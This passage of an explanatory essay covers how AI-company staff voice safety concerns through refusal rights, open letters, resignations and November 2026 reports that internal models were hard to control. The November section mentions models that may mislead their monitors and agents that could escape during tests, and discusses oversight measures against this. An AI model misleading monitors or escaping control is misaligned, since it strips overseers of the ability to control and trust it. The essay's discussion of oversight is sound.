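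Refusing a task is riskier. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse tasks that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this right covers only the worker's own duties, so it doesn't stop anyone else's work. It also fits AI badly, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company and experts disagree about the danger. One person's refusal may achieve little if a colleague takes over the job. A refusal by many people could be very powerful, as OpenAI's directors saw in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

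In July 2026, senior staff at the largest AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). By October, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy (International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026)).

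Others resigned, including David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He left after three and a half years and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". He mainly blames a culture of rushing from launch to launch, and he wants overlapping safeguards like those of a nuclear plant, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he knew the company's procedures well, but by resigning he gave up the chance to object to the next launch from inside.

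### The warnings of November 2026

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

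Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Another suggestion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from agents that escape during a test. Anthropic made the same point in its reply, writing that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

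Mills's two dozen sources are anonymous and make up a small fraction of the two companies' staff. Outsiders cannot examine the tests the sources described, but some of what they said matches public statements. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, quoting Amodei's essay.

If the sources are right that models can mislead their monitors, companies should rely less on software that has to recognise bad behaviour. Approval points and simple triggers, such as any contact with the internet, would matter more. So would employees, who may notice that a model's explanation does not match what it did.

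Congressman Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year to act, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Testimony could help Congress decide whether to give a regulator the power to halt training. Passing such a law would take months at best, and until then an employee with an urgent warning still has to convince someone inside the company.
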